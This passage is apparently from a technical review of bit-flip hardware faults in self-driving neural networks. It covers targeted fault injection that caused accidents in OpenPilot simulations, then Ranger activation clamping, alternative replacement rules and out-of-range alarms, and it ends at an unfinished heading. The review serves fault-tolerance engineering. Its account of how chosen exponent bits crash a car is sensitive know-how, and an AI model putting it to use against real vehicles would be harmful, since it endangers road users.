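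Zhao and colleagues tested OpenPilot 0.8.9 in CARLA. The car started 50 metres behind another vehicle at 35 mph, in four scenarios: a curved lane, a slowdown at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. Five types of fault made the car accelerate, steer left, steer right, accelerate while steering left, or accelerate while steering right. Each type was run 20 times in each scenario, for 400 drives of up to 60 seconds.

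For comparison, they also flipped bits in random weights and in the 50 or 20 top-ranked weights, and they tried flipping bits at a random time between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive.

| Time of the flips | Choice of bits | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | None | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random weights | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Top 50 weights | 0% | 1% | 0% |
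| Random | Top 20 weights | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Random | Effect on path | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Risky moment | Random weights | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Risky moment | Top 50 weights | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Risky moment | Top 20 weights | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Risky moment | Effect on path | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. Waiting for a risky moment to flip the bits raised the accident rate only from 80.5% to 85.5%, though it cut the average time for a hazard to develop from 6.5 seconds to 3.6. Faults in random or top-50 weights were almost harmless regardless of timing.

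Steering faults were the most dangerous. Bit flips that steered the car to the right made it leave its lane in every run, after 1.3 seconds on average, and 87.5% of those runs ended in a side collision. Flips that only made the car accelerate caused a collision with the vehicle ahead in 44% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues say that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the best alternative. This figure matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 118.25%, divided by the sum for the top 20 weights at random times, 4%. It therefore counts a run twice if the car both followed too closely and left its lane, and it includes the 1% of runs in which the car left its lane without any fault. The accident rates, 85.5% against 3%, are a cleaner comparison and give a similar ratio of 28.5.

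The method also worked on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. This format has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.05 into about 3,300 instead of 10^37. In 40 runs with flips chosen to cause acceleration, the car followed too closely in 35%, left its lane in 50% and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. Faults in the top 50 weights caused one hazard in 40 runs and no accidents. Flipped weights can therefore cause hazards in this network as well as in the older Supercombo network, but these runs covered only two scenarios and one type of fault.

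STAFI's rates are closer to what an attacker could achieve than to what an average bit flip would do, because a random fault would almost never hit the bits STAFI selects. SECDED would correct both flips in a pair if the two weights were in different memory words, although Zhao and colleagues describe their double flips as beyond what it can correct.

### Why importance ranking failed in the newer study

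Faults in OpenPilot's top 50 weights caused hazards in 22.7% of runs in the 2024 study, but no more hazards than fault-free driving in the 2026 study. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the importance score doesn't capture which faults are dangerous, but their experiment differed from the earlier one in several ways.

The most likely reason is the choice of bits. The 2024 study flipped two random bits in one weight, which hit the exponent 44% of the time. The 2026 comparison runs flipped only sign bits, in two different weights, which left the size of each weight unchanged. STAFI could choose exponent bits and often did, so it had more damaging bits to choose from as well as a better way of choosing them. Random faults were also less harmful in 2026 than in 2024, as expected if sign flips are mild.

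Timing may have contributed. The 2024 faults were present for the whole drive, and those in top-ranked weights took at least 15 seconds to cause a hazard. In the 2026 runs with random timing, the flips came 20 to 40 seconds into a 60-second drive, so slow-building hazards had less time to appear.

The driving scenarios probably don't explain the gap. Braking traffic and a vehicle cutting in should make hazards more likely than a curved road, yet the newer study found fewer. The sample sizes don't explain it either. A study needs at least 200 runs to observe a rate of 0.5%, and if 200 runs produce no case of following too closely, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, compared with the 7.9% found in the 2024 study.

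A fair test would flip the same kinds of bits at the same moments in both the top-ranked weights and the weights STAFI chooses. Until someone runs that test, the 2026 results are good evidence that STAFI finds dangerous faults, but weak evidence against importance ranking. STAFI itself uses that ranking to narrow its search to 100 weights.

### Why steering error on recorded frames is misleading

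Simulated driving is slow, so many researchers test networks on recorded images instead. They compare each steering command with the correct one and average the errors. The recording doesn't change when the network steers badly, so the next image always shows the car where the original driver put it.

This hides the difference between errors that cancel out and errors that add up. In the simple car model that Jha and colleagues use, the turning rate is v · tan(δ) / L, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. If the wheels are off by a constant small angle on a straight road, the sideways drift after t seconds is roughly:

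drift = v² · tan(δ) · t² / (2L)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with 2.7 metres between the axles, an uncorrected steering error of 1 degree moves the car 0.7 metres sideways after one second and 2.9 metres after two. If the error instead switches between 1 degree left and 1 degree right on every frame, the car barely leaves its path. A controller with either error has the same average absolute error on recorded frames, 1 degree.

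A weight fault can easily cause a constant steering error. An activation fault may turn the wheel much further, but the controller can usually correct it over the following frames.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that a network's steering error on recorded frames only weakly predicts how well it drives. They tested 45 steering networks on recordings and then in the CARLA driving simulator. Among the better half, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of successful trips had a magnitude of only 0.39 out of a possible 1. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most trips while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

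Adding images from two side-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether the network can recover.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared tests on recorded frames with driving tests for three steering networks, using 90 scenarios for each network. A network passed the recorded test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the driving test if it stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the recorded test but failed the driving test. In one case the error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

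These networks failed 83% of the driving tests overall. Even when they had passed the recorded test, they failed 77% of the driving tests, so a pass was weak evidence of safety. Failing the recorded test was more informative, since 74 of the 76 cases that failed it also failed when driving.

None of these networks had flipped bits, but the same problem affects the SDC rates in fault studies. With a threshold of 15 degrees, a weight fault that makes the network steer 5 degrees too far left on every frame doesn't count as an SDC, although it could soon take the car off the road. An SDC can also be harmless. In Jha and colleagues' random tests, 1.93% of single-bit flips corrupted the commands sent to the car, but the car recovered every time.

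Recorded frames can still help in choosing which faults to test. STAFI uses recorded driving to choose which bits to flip, and flipping those bits caused accidents in most simulated drives. For each flip, it measures how far the path moves in one direction, so errors to the left and right cancel out in the average.

Closed-loop results depend on the driving task. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran a driving system with separate perception, planning and control programs on an embedded computer connected to CARLA, and flipped bits in the processor's registers. Faults in the planning program did more harm during overtaking than during other driving tasks, while faults in the control program were especially harmful on sharp curves. LBC's 5.9% hazard rate comes from a single curved road in cloudy weather and could be quite different at a busy intersection.

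## Adding Ranger to a network: finding the bounds and placing them

If very large numbers cause most of the danger, limiting how large the numbers inside the network can become reduces it. Ranger does this by adding a few operations to a trained network. They replace any activation above its layer's normal maximum with that maximum, and any activation below the normal minimum with that minimum. Ranger does not change the weights or require retraining, and it does not need to detect whether a fault has occurred.

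Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) designed and tested Ranger for activation faults. Limiting activations can also reduce the damage from a corrupted weight, but their results don't show by how much.

### Why limiting size should help

One of the method's two premises is that most operations in a network are monotone, meaning that as the input rises, the output either never falls or never rises. Monotone operations include multiplication by a fixed weight, ReLU, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a feature map. If two flips could hit the same number, the one that changes it more should therefore change the network's output at least as much as the other.

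A whole network follows this rule only roughly, because it adds up many such operations with positive and negative weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, give an example of a function that breaks it:

f(x) = 100 · max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

If a fault raises x from 0 to 1, the output changes by −1. If it raises x to 1.01, the output changes by only −0.01, so the larger error does less harm. But if it raises x to 2, the output changes by 98. The rule fails for some small errors but holds for the large ones that Ranger is meant to remove.

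The results of BinFI, a fault-injection tool that looks for dangerous bits by binary search, are indirect evidence for the premise. If flipping one bit of a number corrupts the output, BinFI counts the higher bits as dangerous too and searches the lower ones. In eight machine-learning programs, it found 99.56% of the dangerous bits with about a fifth of the work of testing every bit. It would have missed far more if large errors were often harmless.

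The other premise is that networks tolerate small errors. Monotonicity only ranks the possible errors in one number, so it doesn't guarantee that the smaller ones are safe. Classifiers can be expected to tolerate them because a small error changes the label only if it raises another label's score above the top one. A steering network has no such margin, so every error in its final output changes the steering command, and safety depends on whether the car can tolerate that change.

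### Recording the bounds

Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, have built-in bounds. The output of tanh, for example, always lies between −1 and 1. ReLU has no upper bound, so the engineer has to measure one by running the fault-free network on sample images and recording the largest value that each activation layer produces. All the feature maps in a layer share the same bounds.

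Chen and colleagues found the bounds using a random 20% of the training data. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they ran 186,056 images, which took about an hour. The recorded maximum in each layer stopped rising long before the end. They estimated that using all the training data would take less than six hours. An engineer needs to find the bounds only once, before the network goes into use.

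If a bound is too low, Ranger will clip healthy values. The risk is easy to estimate when new images come from the same source as the sample. Among n sampled images and one new one, each is equally likely to contain the largest value, so the new image exceeds the recorded maximum with a probability of 1/(n + 1) in each layer. For VGG16's 13 activation layers and a test set of 50,000 images, this predicts:

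50,000 × 13 / 186,057 ≈ 3.5 cases

Chen and colleagues found 5 cases in 50,000, close to the prediction.

This calculation suits driving images less well because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. 100,000 frames from a few sunny afternoons vary much less than 100,000 unrelated photographs. The car may later meet snow, a low sun or a dark tunnel, and fault-free activations could then exceed the bounds far more often. Chen and colleagues accept that unrepresentative data could lower a network's accuracy, but they expect the loss to be small because a clipped value still equals the highest value seen in the sample. Their steering tests can't show whether they are right, because the frames used to set the bounds and to check accuracy came from the same driving dataset.

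### Placing the clamps

The added operation, a clamp, is:

output = min(max(x, lower bound), upper bound)

The placement procedure goes through the network once, from the first operation to the last:

1. Clamp the output of every activation function to the bounds of that layer.
2. If the next operation is max pooling, average pooling or a reshape, clamp its output to the same bounds.
3. If the next operation is a concatenation, which joins the outputs of two activation layers, clamp its output to the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds.

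The second and third steps need no new measurements. Max pooling picks one of its inputs, average pooling produces a value between the smallest and the largest, and reshaping and concatenation only rearrange values. Without a fault, none of these operations can produce a number outside the range of its inputs, so the extra clamps never change a correct value that has passed the first clamp.

Bounds on later operations matter because a flip can occur after the activation function. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first ReLU has an upper bound of 10 and the second has an upper bound of 1,000. Between them are a max-pooling operation and a convolution with several kernels, each of which copies its input. The correct pooling output is 2, but a flip adds 1,024 to make it 1,026. Every kernel copies the wrong number, so the convolution outputs a row of 1,026s.

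With clamps only on the two ReLUs, the second clamp cuts each 1,026 to 1,000, which barely helps because the correct value is 2. Extending the first ReLU's bound to the pooling operation lets Ranger cut the 1,026 to 10 before the convolution copies it, so the outputs are all 10. This is still five times the correct value, but the error falls from 998 to 8.

As printed, the algorithm checks only the operation directly after each activation function. In many networks, the activation function is followed by a pooling operation and then a reshape, so the reshape would get no clamp. By the same reasoning, the engineer can pass the bound along the whole chain.

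The chain ends at the next convolution or fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input). These layers compute weighted sums, so a fault-free output can be much larger than any input, and the earlier bound no longer applies. An error that starts there continues until the next activation function, where Ranger clamps it to that function's bound.

An earlier defence by Hong and colleagues shows why the placement matters. It replaces ReLU with a bounded function such as tanh, which requires retraining the network. Chen and colleagues tried this on five networks. It made no difference in those that already used tanh, because they had no ReLU to replace and tanh doesn't limit errors from bit flips that occur after it. Ranger did reduce silent data corruption in the tanh networks.

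Transformers, networks that compare all parts of an image with one another, may need bounds in different places because they rely on large linear layers. *Global Clipper* (2024), a method for object-detection transformers, adds bounds to the linear layers as well as the activation functions. This is relevant to OpenPilot, whose 2026 release uses a small transformer to choose driving actions.

### The same clamp with a corrupted weight

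When a bit flip makes a positive weight in an early layer enormous, Ranger cuts the resulting sums to the layer's upper bound. A feature map that should respond to a few edges in the picture then holds that bound almost everywhere, on every frame.

An activation fault typically leaves only a few values at the bound, and the next layer adds these to many correct values, so they may have little effect. A weight fault gives the next layer a whole map of wrong values, each within the normal range. It is therefore much less safe to assume that the network will tolerate the errors left after clipping when the fault is in a weight.

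### Results on eight networks

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers and two steering networks, Dave and Comma.ai. Among the classifiers, LeNet reads handwritten digits, VGG11 recognizes traffic signs, and VGG16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

For each test, they flipped one random bit in the result of one operation, with values stored as 32-bit fixed-point numbers. They used 3,000 flips for the three large photograph classifiers and 5,000 for the other networks. They also repeated the main test with 16-bit numbers and tried two to five flips at once on four of the networks. For the steering networks, the silent data corruption (SDC) rates below are averages over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees.

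| Networks | Fault | SDC without Ranger | SDC with Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers | One flip, 32-bit | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34-fold |
| Comma.ai | One flip, 32-bit | 24.98% | 0.49% | 51-fold |
| Dave | One flip, 32-bit | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8-fold |
| All eight | One flip, 16-bit | 15.11% | 0.93% | 16-fold |
| LeNet and ResNet | Two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% | 55-fold |
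| Dave and Comma.ai | Two to five flips | 58.38% | 6.97% | 8.4-fold |

Ranger reduced LeNet's SDC rate from about 20% to zero. In Comma.ai, it removed every deviation above 120 degrees.

Several simultaneous bit flips did far more damage to unprotected networks than a single flip. With Ranger, the classifiers' SDC rate stayed about the same however many bits flipped, because Ranger clamps every out-of-range value. The steering networks' SDC rate still rose with the number of flips, even with Ranger. Chen and colleagues explain that several small errors can leave a classifier's label unchanged but will add up in a steering angle.

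Each network processed only ten images, all of which it handled correctly when no faults were injected. The stated margins of error, at most about 1.5 percentage points in the main tests, account for the random choice of bit flips but not the choice of images. Ten frames are a third of a second of driving at Dave's frame rate. Images with more bends or worse light could give different SDC rates.

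In the earlier example of a processor with 1,000 FIT of arithmetic faults, if every SDC were dangerous, Ranger would cut Comma.ai's failure rate from 250 FIT to about 5, below the ASIL D target of 10 for cars. Dave's would fall from 204 FIT to about 74. Most of these SDCs are probably not dangerous, because the next frame usually corrects the command.

### Why Ranger helped Dave less

Chen and colleagues blame Dave's arctangent output. Ranger makes errors smaller but doesn't remove them. If an error of 8 is left in a final number that should be 0, the arctangent turns it into 83 degrees, which exceeds three of the four thresholds. In a network that works in degrees, the same error exceeds none of them. (The comparison is a little unfair, because a network that works in degrees has to produce larger numbers in its last layers, so its leftover errors are probably larger too.)

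The arctangent comes from a public rebuild of Dave by a programmer called SullyChen, which the Ranger experiments used. Nvidia's design outputs the inverse of the turning radius and has no arctangent, so Dave's poor result may not apply to Nvidia's original. In *Nvidia Autopilot Model*, dvbuntu (2017) noticed the same arctangent when writing another version of the network, and replaced it with the similarly shaped tanh.

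To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a new Dave that outputs degrees. Its root-mean-square error on recorded frames was 6.07 degrees, compared with 9.81 for the old one. With Ranger, 2.23% of flips caused a deviation above 120 degrees, down from 4.01% in the old network. The change helped, but Comma.ai had no such deviations, so the arctangent can explain only part of the difference between Dave and Comma.ai.

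### The headline figure for steering

Chen and colleagues summarize the results for the two steering networks as a fall in the SDC rate from 23.76% to 2.49%. The averages in the table show a smaller fall, from 22.70% without Ranger to 3.92% with it.

Chen and colleagues mention late in the paper that the 2.49% figure uses the retrained Dave. Comma.ai's rate was 0.49%, so the retrained Dave's rate must have been about 4.49% if the figure is an average that weights the two networks equally.

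The starting figure of 23.76% is harder to explain. It would require an unprotected SDC rate of 22.54% for Dave, but the original network's rate was 20.42%, and the only average Chen and colleagues give for the retrained one is 49.49%. Ranger reduced the SDC rate 5.8-fold for the two networks as first tested, not 9.5-fold as the headline figures imply.

### Tighter bounds

An engineer can also set the bound below the largest recorded value. A bound at the 99.9th percentile clips the largest 0.1% of the recorded activations, even when there is no fault. Chen and colleagues tried several such bounds on the retrained Dave and measured its accuracy without faults.

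| Upper bound | Root-mean-square error | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.07° | 2.65° |
| Largest recorded value | 6.07° | 2.65° |
| 99.9th percentile | 8.57° | 2.88° |
| 99th percentile | 12.37° | 4.08° |
| 98th percentile | 13.94° | 4.88° |

Setting the bounds at the 99.9th percentile instead of the largest value cut the SDC rate at the 120-degree threshold from 2.23% to 0.27%. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. That fairly describes the average deviation, which rose by 9%, but the root-mean-square error rose by 41%.

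The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large deviations, so this gap means that some frames became much worse. For example, both increases would fit the error growing by 160 degrees in about one frame in 700 and staying the same in the rest. Sharp turns could produce this pattern, because the network may need its largest activations to produce its largest steering angles. Chen and colleagues don't break the errors down by frame, so this is only a guess.

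The benefit is tiny by comparison. At 1,000 FIT, the processor has one arithmetic fault per million hours of driving. The tighter bound prevents a deviation above 120 degrees in about 2% of those faults, or once in 51 million hours. If one frame in 700 went badly wrong, the car would have about 150 bad frames per hour of driving. Even if the one-in-700 estimate is far too high, the tighter bound seems to do more harm than good as protection against activation faults. A car in a high-radiation environment would benefit more, and Chen and colleagues suggest tighter bounds for systems more prone to faults.

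They may also have used the tighter bound in their comparison with the tanh method. They report that with Ranger, at most 0.27% of flips caused deviations above 120 degrees in the two steering networks, compared with 4.76% to 9.48% with tanh. But with Ranger's ordinary bound, the rate was 4.01% for the original Dave and 2.23% for the retrained one. Only the retrained network with the 99.9th-percentile bound had a rate of 0.27%, so part of Ranger's advantage in that comparison probably comes with a loss of accuracy.

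### Accuracy, time and memory

Ranger did not measurably change the accuracy of seven of the eight networks when the bound was set to the largest recorded value. SqueezeNet's accuracy rose by 0.004 percentage points, or two photographs out of 50,000.

Ranger also adds little arithmetic. In a convolution layer with 3 × 3 kernels and 64 input maps, each output takes 576 multiplications and about as many additions. The clamp adds two comparisons, which is less than 0.2% more operations. Across the eight networks, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 0.52% more operations. The increase was smallest for VGG16, at about 0.1%, and largest for SqueezeNet, at about 1.6%. It was 0.4% for Dave and 0.3% for Comma.ai.

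The running time may rise by a larger percentage than the operation count, because the processor may have to read and write every activation again to clamp it, and moving data often takes longer than comparing it. For the object detector in the earlier time budget, a 0.52% increase in running time would add about 0.13 milliseconds per image. Even ten times that would fit into the 7.5 milliseconds left before the next image.

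Ranger stores two numbers per activation layer. VGG16 takes up more than 500 megabytes, and its 13 pairs of bounds would fill 104 bytes at 32 bits per number. Bit flips can also corrupt these bounds. If a flip makes an upper bound enormous, the clamp stops working in that layer. If it makes the bound almost zero, the clamp removes nearly all of the layer's output on every frame. A flip is very unlikely to hit so few bytes, and an engineer could store several copies of them in little extra memory.

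### Why the last layer stays unprotected

Ranger doesn't help in the last layer, because the values there are the network's output. A wrong steering command of −46°, for example, is well within the normal range, so no reasonable bound would catch it. If a fault produced a command of 5,000°, a clamp could reduce it to the largest normal angle, but the car would still turn as sharply as it ever had in the recorded data. In earlier layers, the network combines a clamped value with many others, which can outweigh it.

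Chen and colleagues confirmed in their experiments that limiting the last layer did not work. They then excluded that layer from fault injection, so their SDC rates don't include flips in it. The omission hardly affects the result for VGG16, where the last layer holds only 0.0047% of the values that a fault could corrupt. To protect the last layer, they suggest computing it twice and comparing the answers. This would take little computation for Dave as well, since its last layer only multiplies ten numbers by ten weights and adds them up.

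A duplicate calculation would catch an arithmetic fault in the last layer but not a corrupted weight, because both calculations would use the same wrong weight from memory and produce the same wrong angle.

### Infinity and NaN

The fixed-point numbers in the Ranger experiments can't represent infinity or NaN, so Chen and colleagues never tested how the method handles them. In floating-point networks, both can occur. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) defines Ranger's clamp by three cases:

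- if x is greater than the upper bound, output the upper bound
- if x is less than the lower bound, output the lower bound
- otherwise, output x

Infinity is greater than any bound, so the first case turns it into an ordinary number. A NaN is neither greater nor less than anything, so it falls into the third case and passes through unchanged. The version with min and max functions is less predictable because some software libraries return NaN if either input is NaN, while others return the non-NaN input, which would replace the NaN with a bound. An engineer has to test this on the software and processor that the car will use.

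A single corrupted weight will rarely produce a NaN before the first clamp, though. Each sum in a convolution uses a given weight only once. If the weight that grew to 1.7 × 10^37 makes its product overflow, the sum contains one infinity and otherwise ordinary numbers, so the result is infinity. Ranger then cuts that infinity to the bound before a later layer can multiply it by zero and create a NaN.

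The exception is a weight with a magnitude of at least 1 but less than 2, which becomes infinity or NaN if its top exponent bit flips. The layer's sums can then be NaN before they reach the clamp. Such weights are uncommon in many networks, and LeNet-5 has none. *Global Clipper* handles this case by setting infinity and NaN to zero, and an engineer could add a similar check to Ranger.

### Networks with 8-bit numbers

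Chen and colleagues expected quantized 8-bit networks to behave much like their 16-bit ones, because the quantization scale lets an 8-bit number cover a similar range. Later work suggests that Ranger adds almost no protection to 8-bit networks, which already clip each layer's output to a range that engineers choose from sample data, much as they choose Ranger's bounds.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that the two ranges were identical in 91% of activation layers, and that Ranger did not lower the attack's success rate on any network. The attack flips bits in biases, which a layer adds to every cell of a feature map. Such a flip pushes the whole map to the bound on every input, and Ranger leaves it there. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) also reports that Ranger performed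 the same as ordinary clipping in an 8-bit network.

### Ranger in Intel's software

Chen and colleagues presented Ranger at a 2021 conference on dependable computing, and Intel built it into OpenVINO, its toolkit for running trained networks. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Reliable*, an article from the researchers' department at the University of British Columbia (UBC ECE), Zitao Chen attributed Ranger's appeal to its low overhead and the few changes it requires to a program.

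OpenVINO's *Protecting Deep Learning Model through Range Supervision* describes Intel's version, which adds a clamp after each of seven kinds of activation function, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It doesn't mention clamps after pooling, reshape or concatenation. Without them, the pooling fault in the earlier example would leave values of 1,000 instead of 10.

By default, Intel's version also records the bounds from only 300 images. By the same calculation as for VGG16, about one new image in 300 would exceed the recorded maximum in any given layer. At 30 frames per second, that is roughly 360 frames an hour per layer, although many of these values would be only slightly too high. The engineer can use more images, but set-up then takes longer.

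OpenVINO's example of the feature uses a weight fault, which the Ranger experiments didn't cover. After the "most significant bit" of one weight in the object detector YOLOv3 was flipped, the clamps restored the network's original detections in a traffic picture. Intel probably means the top exponent bit, because the first bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight is the sign, and flipping it wouldn't change the weight's magnitude. This single example shows that clamping can work against a weight fault, but not how often it does.

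Intel labelled the feature experimental and has since dropped the tool that contained it, the Post-training Optimization Tool. OpenVINO's *Legacy Features and Components* lists the tool as discontinued with version 2024.0. It recommends Intel's Neural Network Compression Framework, which it says offers "the same functionality", but doesn't mention range supervision. UBC ECE's *Transforming Hardware Faults in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) still describes Ranger as adopted by OpenVINO for practical use. Neither of the university's articles names a car maker that uses Ranger. Engineers who want Ranger in a current network can add it themselves, since every major machine-learning library has the min and max functions it needs.

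## Choosing what replaces an out-of-range activation

When an activation exceeds its layer's upper bound, Ranger replaces it with the bound. Most fault-free activations are much smaller than the bound, so the replacement can still be far from the correct value. Other methods use zero or try to estimate the correct value. The choice matters most for weight faults, which can push a whole feature map out of range on every frame.

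### Five replacement rules

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues compared five rules in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. In the table, x is an activation above its layer's upper bound U, and L is the lower bound, which is zero after a ReLU.

| Rule | What replaces x |
|---|---|
| Clamp (Ranger) | U |
| Zero | 0 |
| Rescale | L + (x − min) · (U − L) / (max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest values in the same feature map |
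| Backflip | U if x is below 2U; 2 if x is between 2U and 2^64 · U; 0 if x is larger |
| Map average | the average value at the same position in the layer's healthy feature maps |

Rescaling brings the corrupted values back into the normal range but keeps their order, so some of the map's pattern survives. The map average uses healthy maps from other kernels, on the assumption that several kernels respond to similar features. A map counts as healthy if none of its values is out of range.

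Backflip chooses a replacement based on which bit probably flipped. A fault-free activation is at most U, and flipping any exponent bit except the top one multiplies it by at most 2^64. A value above 2^64 · U must therefore come from the top exponent bit flipping from 0 to 1. That bit is 0 only in numbers below 2, so the original value was small and Backflip uses zero. A value just above U may come from a flip in a low bit of a number that was already large, so Backflip uses U. For values in between, the original could have been small or large, so Backflip uses 2 as a cautious guess.

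This reasoning applies to a flip in the activation itself. After a weight fault, the activation is a sum of products in which only one factor has a flipped bit. Geissler and colleagues argue that the rule still gives a reasonable value if the weight's input is around 1.

### What the rules do to a corrupted map

Suppose a feature map's true activations are all near 1 and the layer's bounds are 0 and 20. A bit flip makes one weight enormous, and the map's values now range from 2 × 10^36 to 10^37.

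| Rule | New values | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | 20 everywhere | 19 |
| Zero | 0 everywhere | 1 |
| Rescale | from 0 to 20 | up to 19 |
| Backflip | 0 everywhere | 1 |
| Map average | 1.5, if that is the healthy maps' average | 0.5 |

Clamping is sometimes more accurate than zeroing. If the upper bound were 20 and the true value were 18, clamping would leave an error of 2 and zeroing an error of 18. But zeroing gives the smaller error whenever the true value is below half the upper bound. Most activations are that small, because the bound is the largest value the whole layer produced on many thousands of images.

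A clamped feature map disrupts the next layer more than a single clamped value does. With 3 × 3 kernels, it corrupts nine products in every sum, and all nine inputs are wrong in the same direction. Zeroing the map has the same effect as deleting one kernel, which networks often tolerate and engineers do deliberately when they prune a network.

### Results on three classifiers

Geissler and colleagues tested the rules on the image classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. They flipped one or ten bits at a time, choosing only sign and exponent bits because mantissa flips had caused no wrong labels. For weight faults, they ran 1,000 photographs through each of 500 corrupted versions of a network. For activation faults, they injected new faults in each of 100,000 runs. They counted a silent data corruption (SDC) when the network labelled a photograph correctly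 without the fault and incorrectly with it.

| Rule | SDC rate with weight faults | SDC rate with activation faults |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | about 1% or less | below 0.5% |
| Backflip | about 1% or less | below 0.5% |
| Map average | about 1% or less | higher, especially with ten flips |
| Clamp | much higher, especially on VGG-16 and AlexNet | low, except on AlexNet |
| Rescale | between clamping and the other three | highest of the five |

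Without protection, ten weight faults made each network mislabel at least half of the photographs, and ten activation faults at least 32%.

Clamping may have done worse on VGG-16 and AlexNet because their bounds were larger. Upper bounds went up to 360 in VGG-16 and 170 in AlexNet, while ResNet-50's ranged from 1 to 45, depending on the layer. A map clamped to 360 is much further from its usual values than one clamped to 45. Geissler and colleagues themselves point out that VGG-16 and AlexNet have fewer layers.

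The SDC rates exclude every run in which a layer produced an infinity or a NaN. With ten weight faults, that happened in 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs, and none of the rules reduced these shares, though in ResNet-50 they cut the share from 15% to 0.2%. Some of the excluded runs may still have ended with the correct label, because a replacement rule can remove an infinity after it appears. Geissler and colleagues treat the excluded runs as detected errors, which a system could handle by repeating the calculation or switching to a backup. Repeating the calculation wouldn't help with a corrupted weight, so a car would need the backup.

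They didn't publish running times, because PyTorch, the software they used, clamps values in one built-in operation but takes three to set them to zero. They rank the rules by number of operations, with clamping and zeroing needing the fewest, followed by Backflip, the map average and rescaling.

### When zeroing does harm

Chen and colleagues also tried zeroing and rejected it. When they set VGG16's out-of-range values to zero instead of clamping them, the network got three out of five inputs wrong. Their experiment measured something different from the one above, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

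The five inputs are probably the five fault-free cases, out of 50,000, in which VGG16 exceeded its recorded bounds. Chen and colleagues don't say so, but the numbers match, and they describe the damage as a loss of the original model's accuracy. When there is no fault, a value above the bound is a real and unusually strong response to what may be the most important feature in the image, and zeroing deletes it. If the bound is 20 and the true value is 21, clamping causes an error of 1, while zeroing causes an error of 21.

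Geissler and colleagues couldn't have seen this problem, because they had checked that none of their test images produced out-of-range activations without a fault. Their results show which rule is best after a fault. Chen and colleagues' result shows the harm zeroing does when there is no fault, but five inputs are too few to estimate that harm reliably.

A car would run without faults nearly all the time. At 30 frames per second, three spoiled images in 50,000 would be about six spoiled frames an hour. The car would hardly react to these if they were scattered. But an unfamiliar scene could push the same activations over the bound for several seconds, and zeroing would remove the strongest features from every frame during that time.

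Backflip largely avoids this problem because it clamps anything up to twice the bound. It would turn the healthy 21 into 20 and the corrupted 10^37 into 0. An engineer could get a similar effect with less computation by clamping values that are slightly above the bound and zeroing those above, say, 1,000 times the bound. A flip in a weight's top exponent bit usually pushes the corrupted values far above that limit.

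Chen and colleagues also tried replacing out-of-range values with random ones between zero and the bound. In 1,000 fault injections on VGG16, this gave the same accuracy as clamping, though some of the wrong labels differed. They preferred clamping for cars because it always gives the same result for the same input.

### Out-of-range values as an alarm

The car's computer can also use an out-of-range activation as a warning that something is broken. Geissler and colleagues measured how reliable this warning is by flipping one random bit per image, this time in any of the 32 positions, with no protection. Recall is the share of SDCs that triggered a warning. Precision is the share of warnings in which the label was wrong, again leaving out runs with infinity or NaN.

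| Network | Fault | Precision | Recall | SDCs from the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | Weight | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| AlexNet | Weight | 100% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Activation | 98.0% | 100% | 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | Activation | 82.0% | 100% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | Activation | 91.3% | 99.4% | 24.5% |

Nearly all the damage from weight faults came from the top exponent bit, as in the earlier test on LeNet-5. The next three bits of the weights were almost always 1, so flipping one of them only shrank the weight. Activations vary more, so other exponent bits and the sign bit can also do harm.

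The precision figures would be far lower in a car, because every run in the experiment contained a fault. A controller that exceeded its bounds as often as VGG16 did, five times in 50,000 images, would raise about 11 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second. The processor in the earlier FIT example has one arithmetic fault per million hours, so nearly every alarm would be false. Setting the alarm at 1,000 times the bound would remove most of the false alarms and still catch nearly all the harmful weight faults. The computer could also wait until the same feature map has been out of range for several frames, since a corrupted weight persists from frame to frame.

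Recall would probably be lower for a steering network too, because activation errors that stay within the normal range can still change its output. A weight fault that turned the wheel 2 degrees too far might never push an activation over its bound.

### Which mistakes remain

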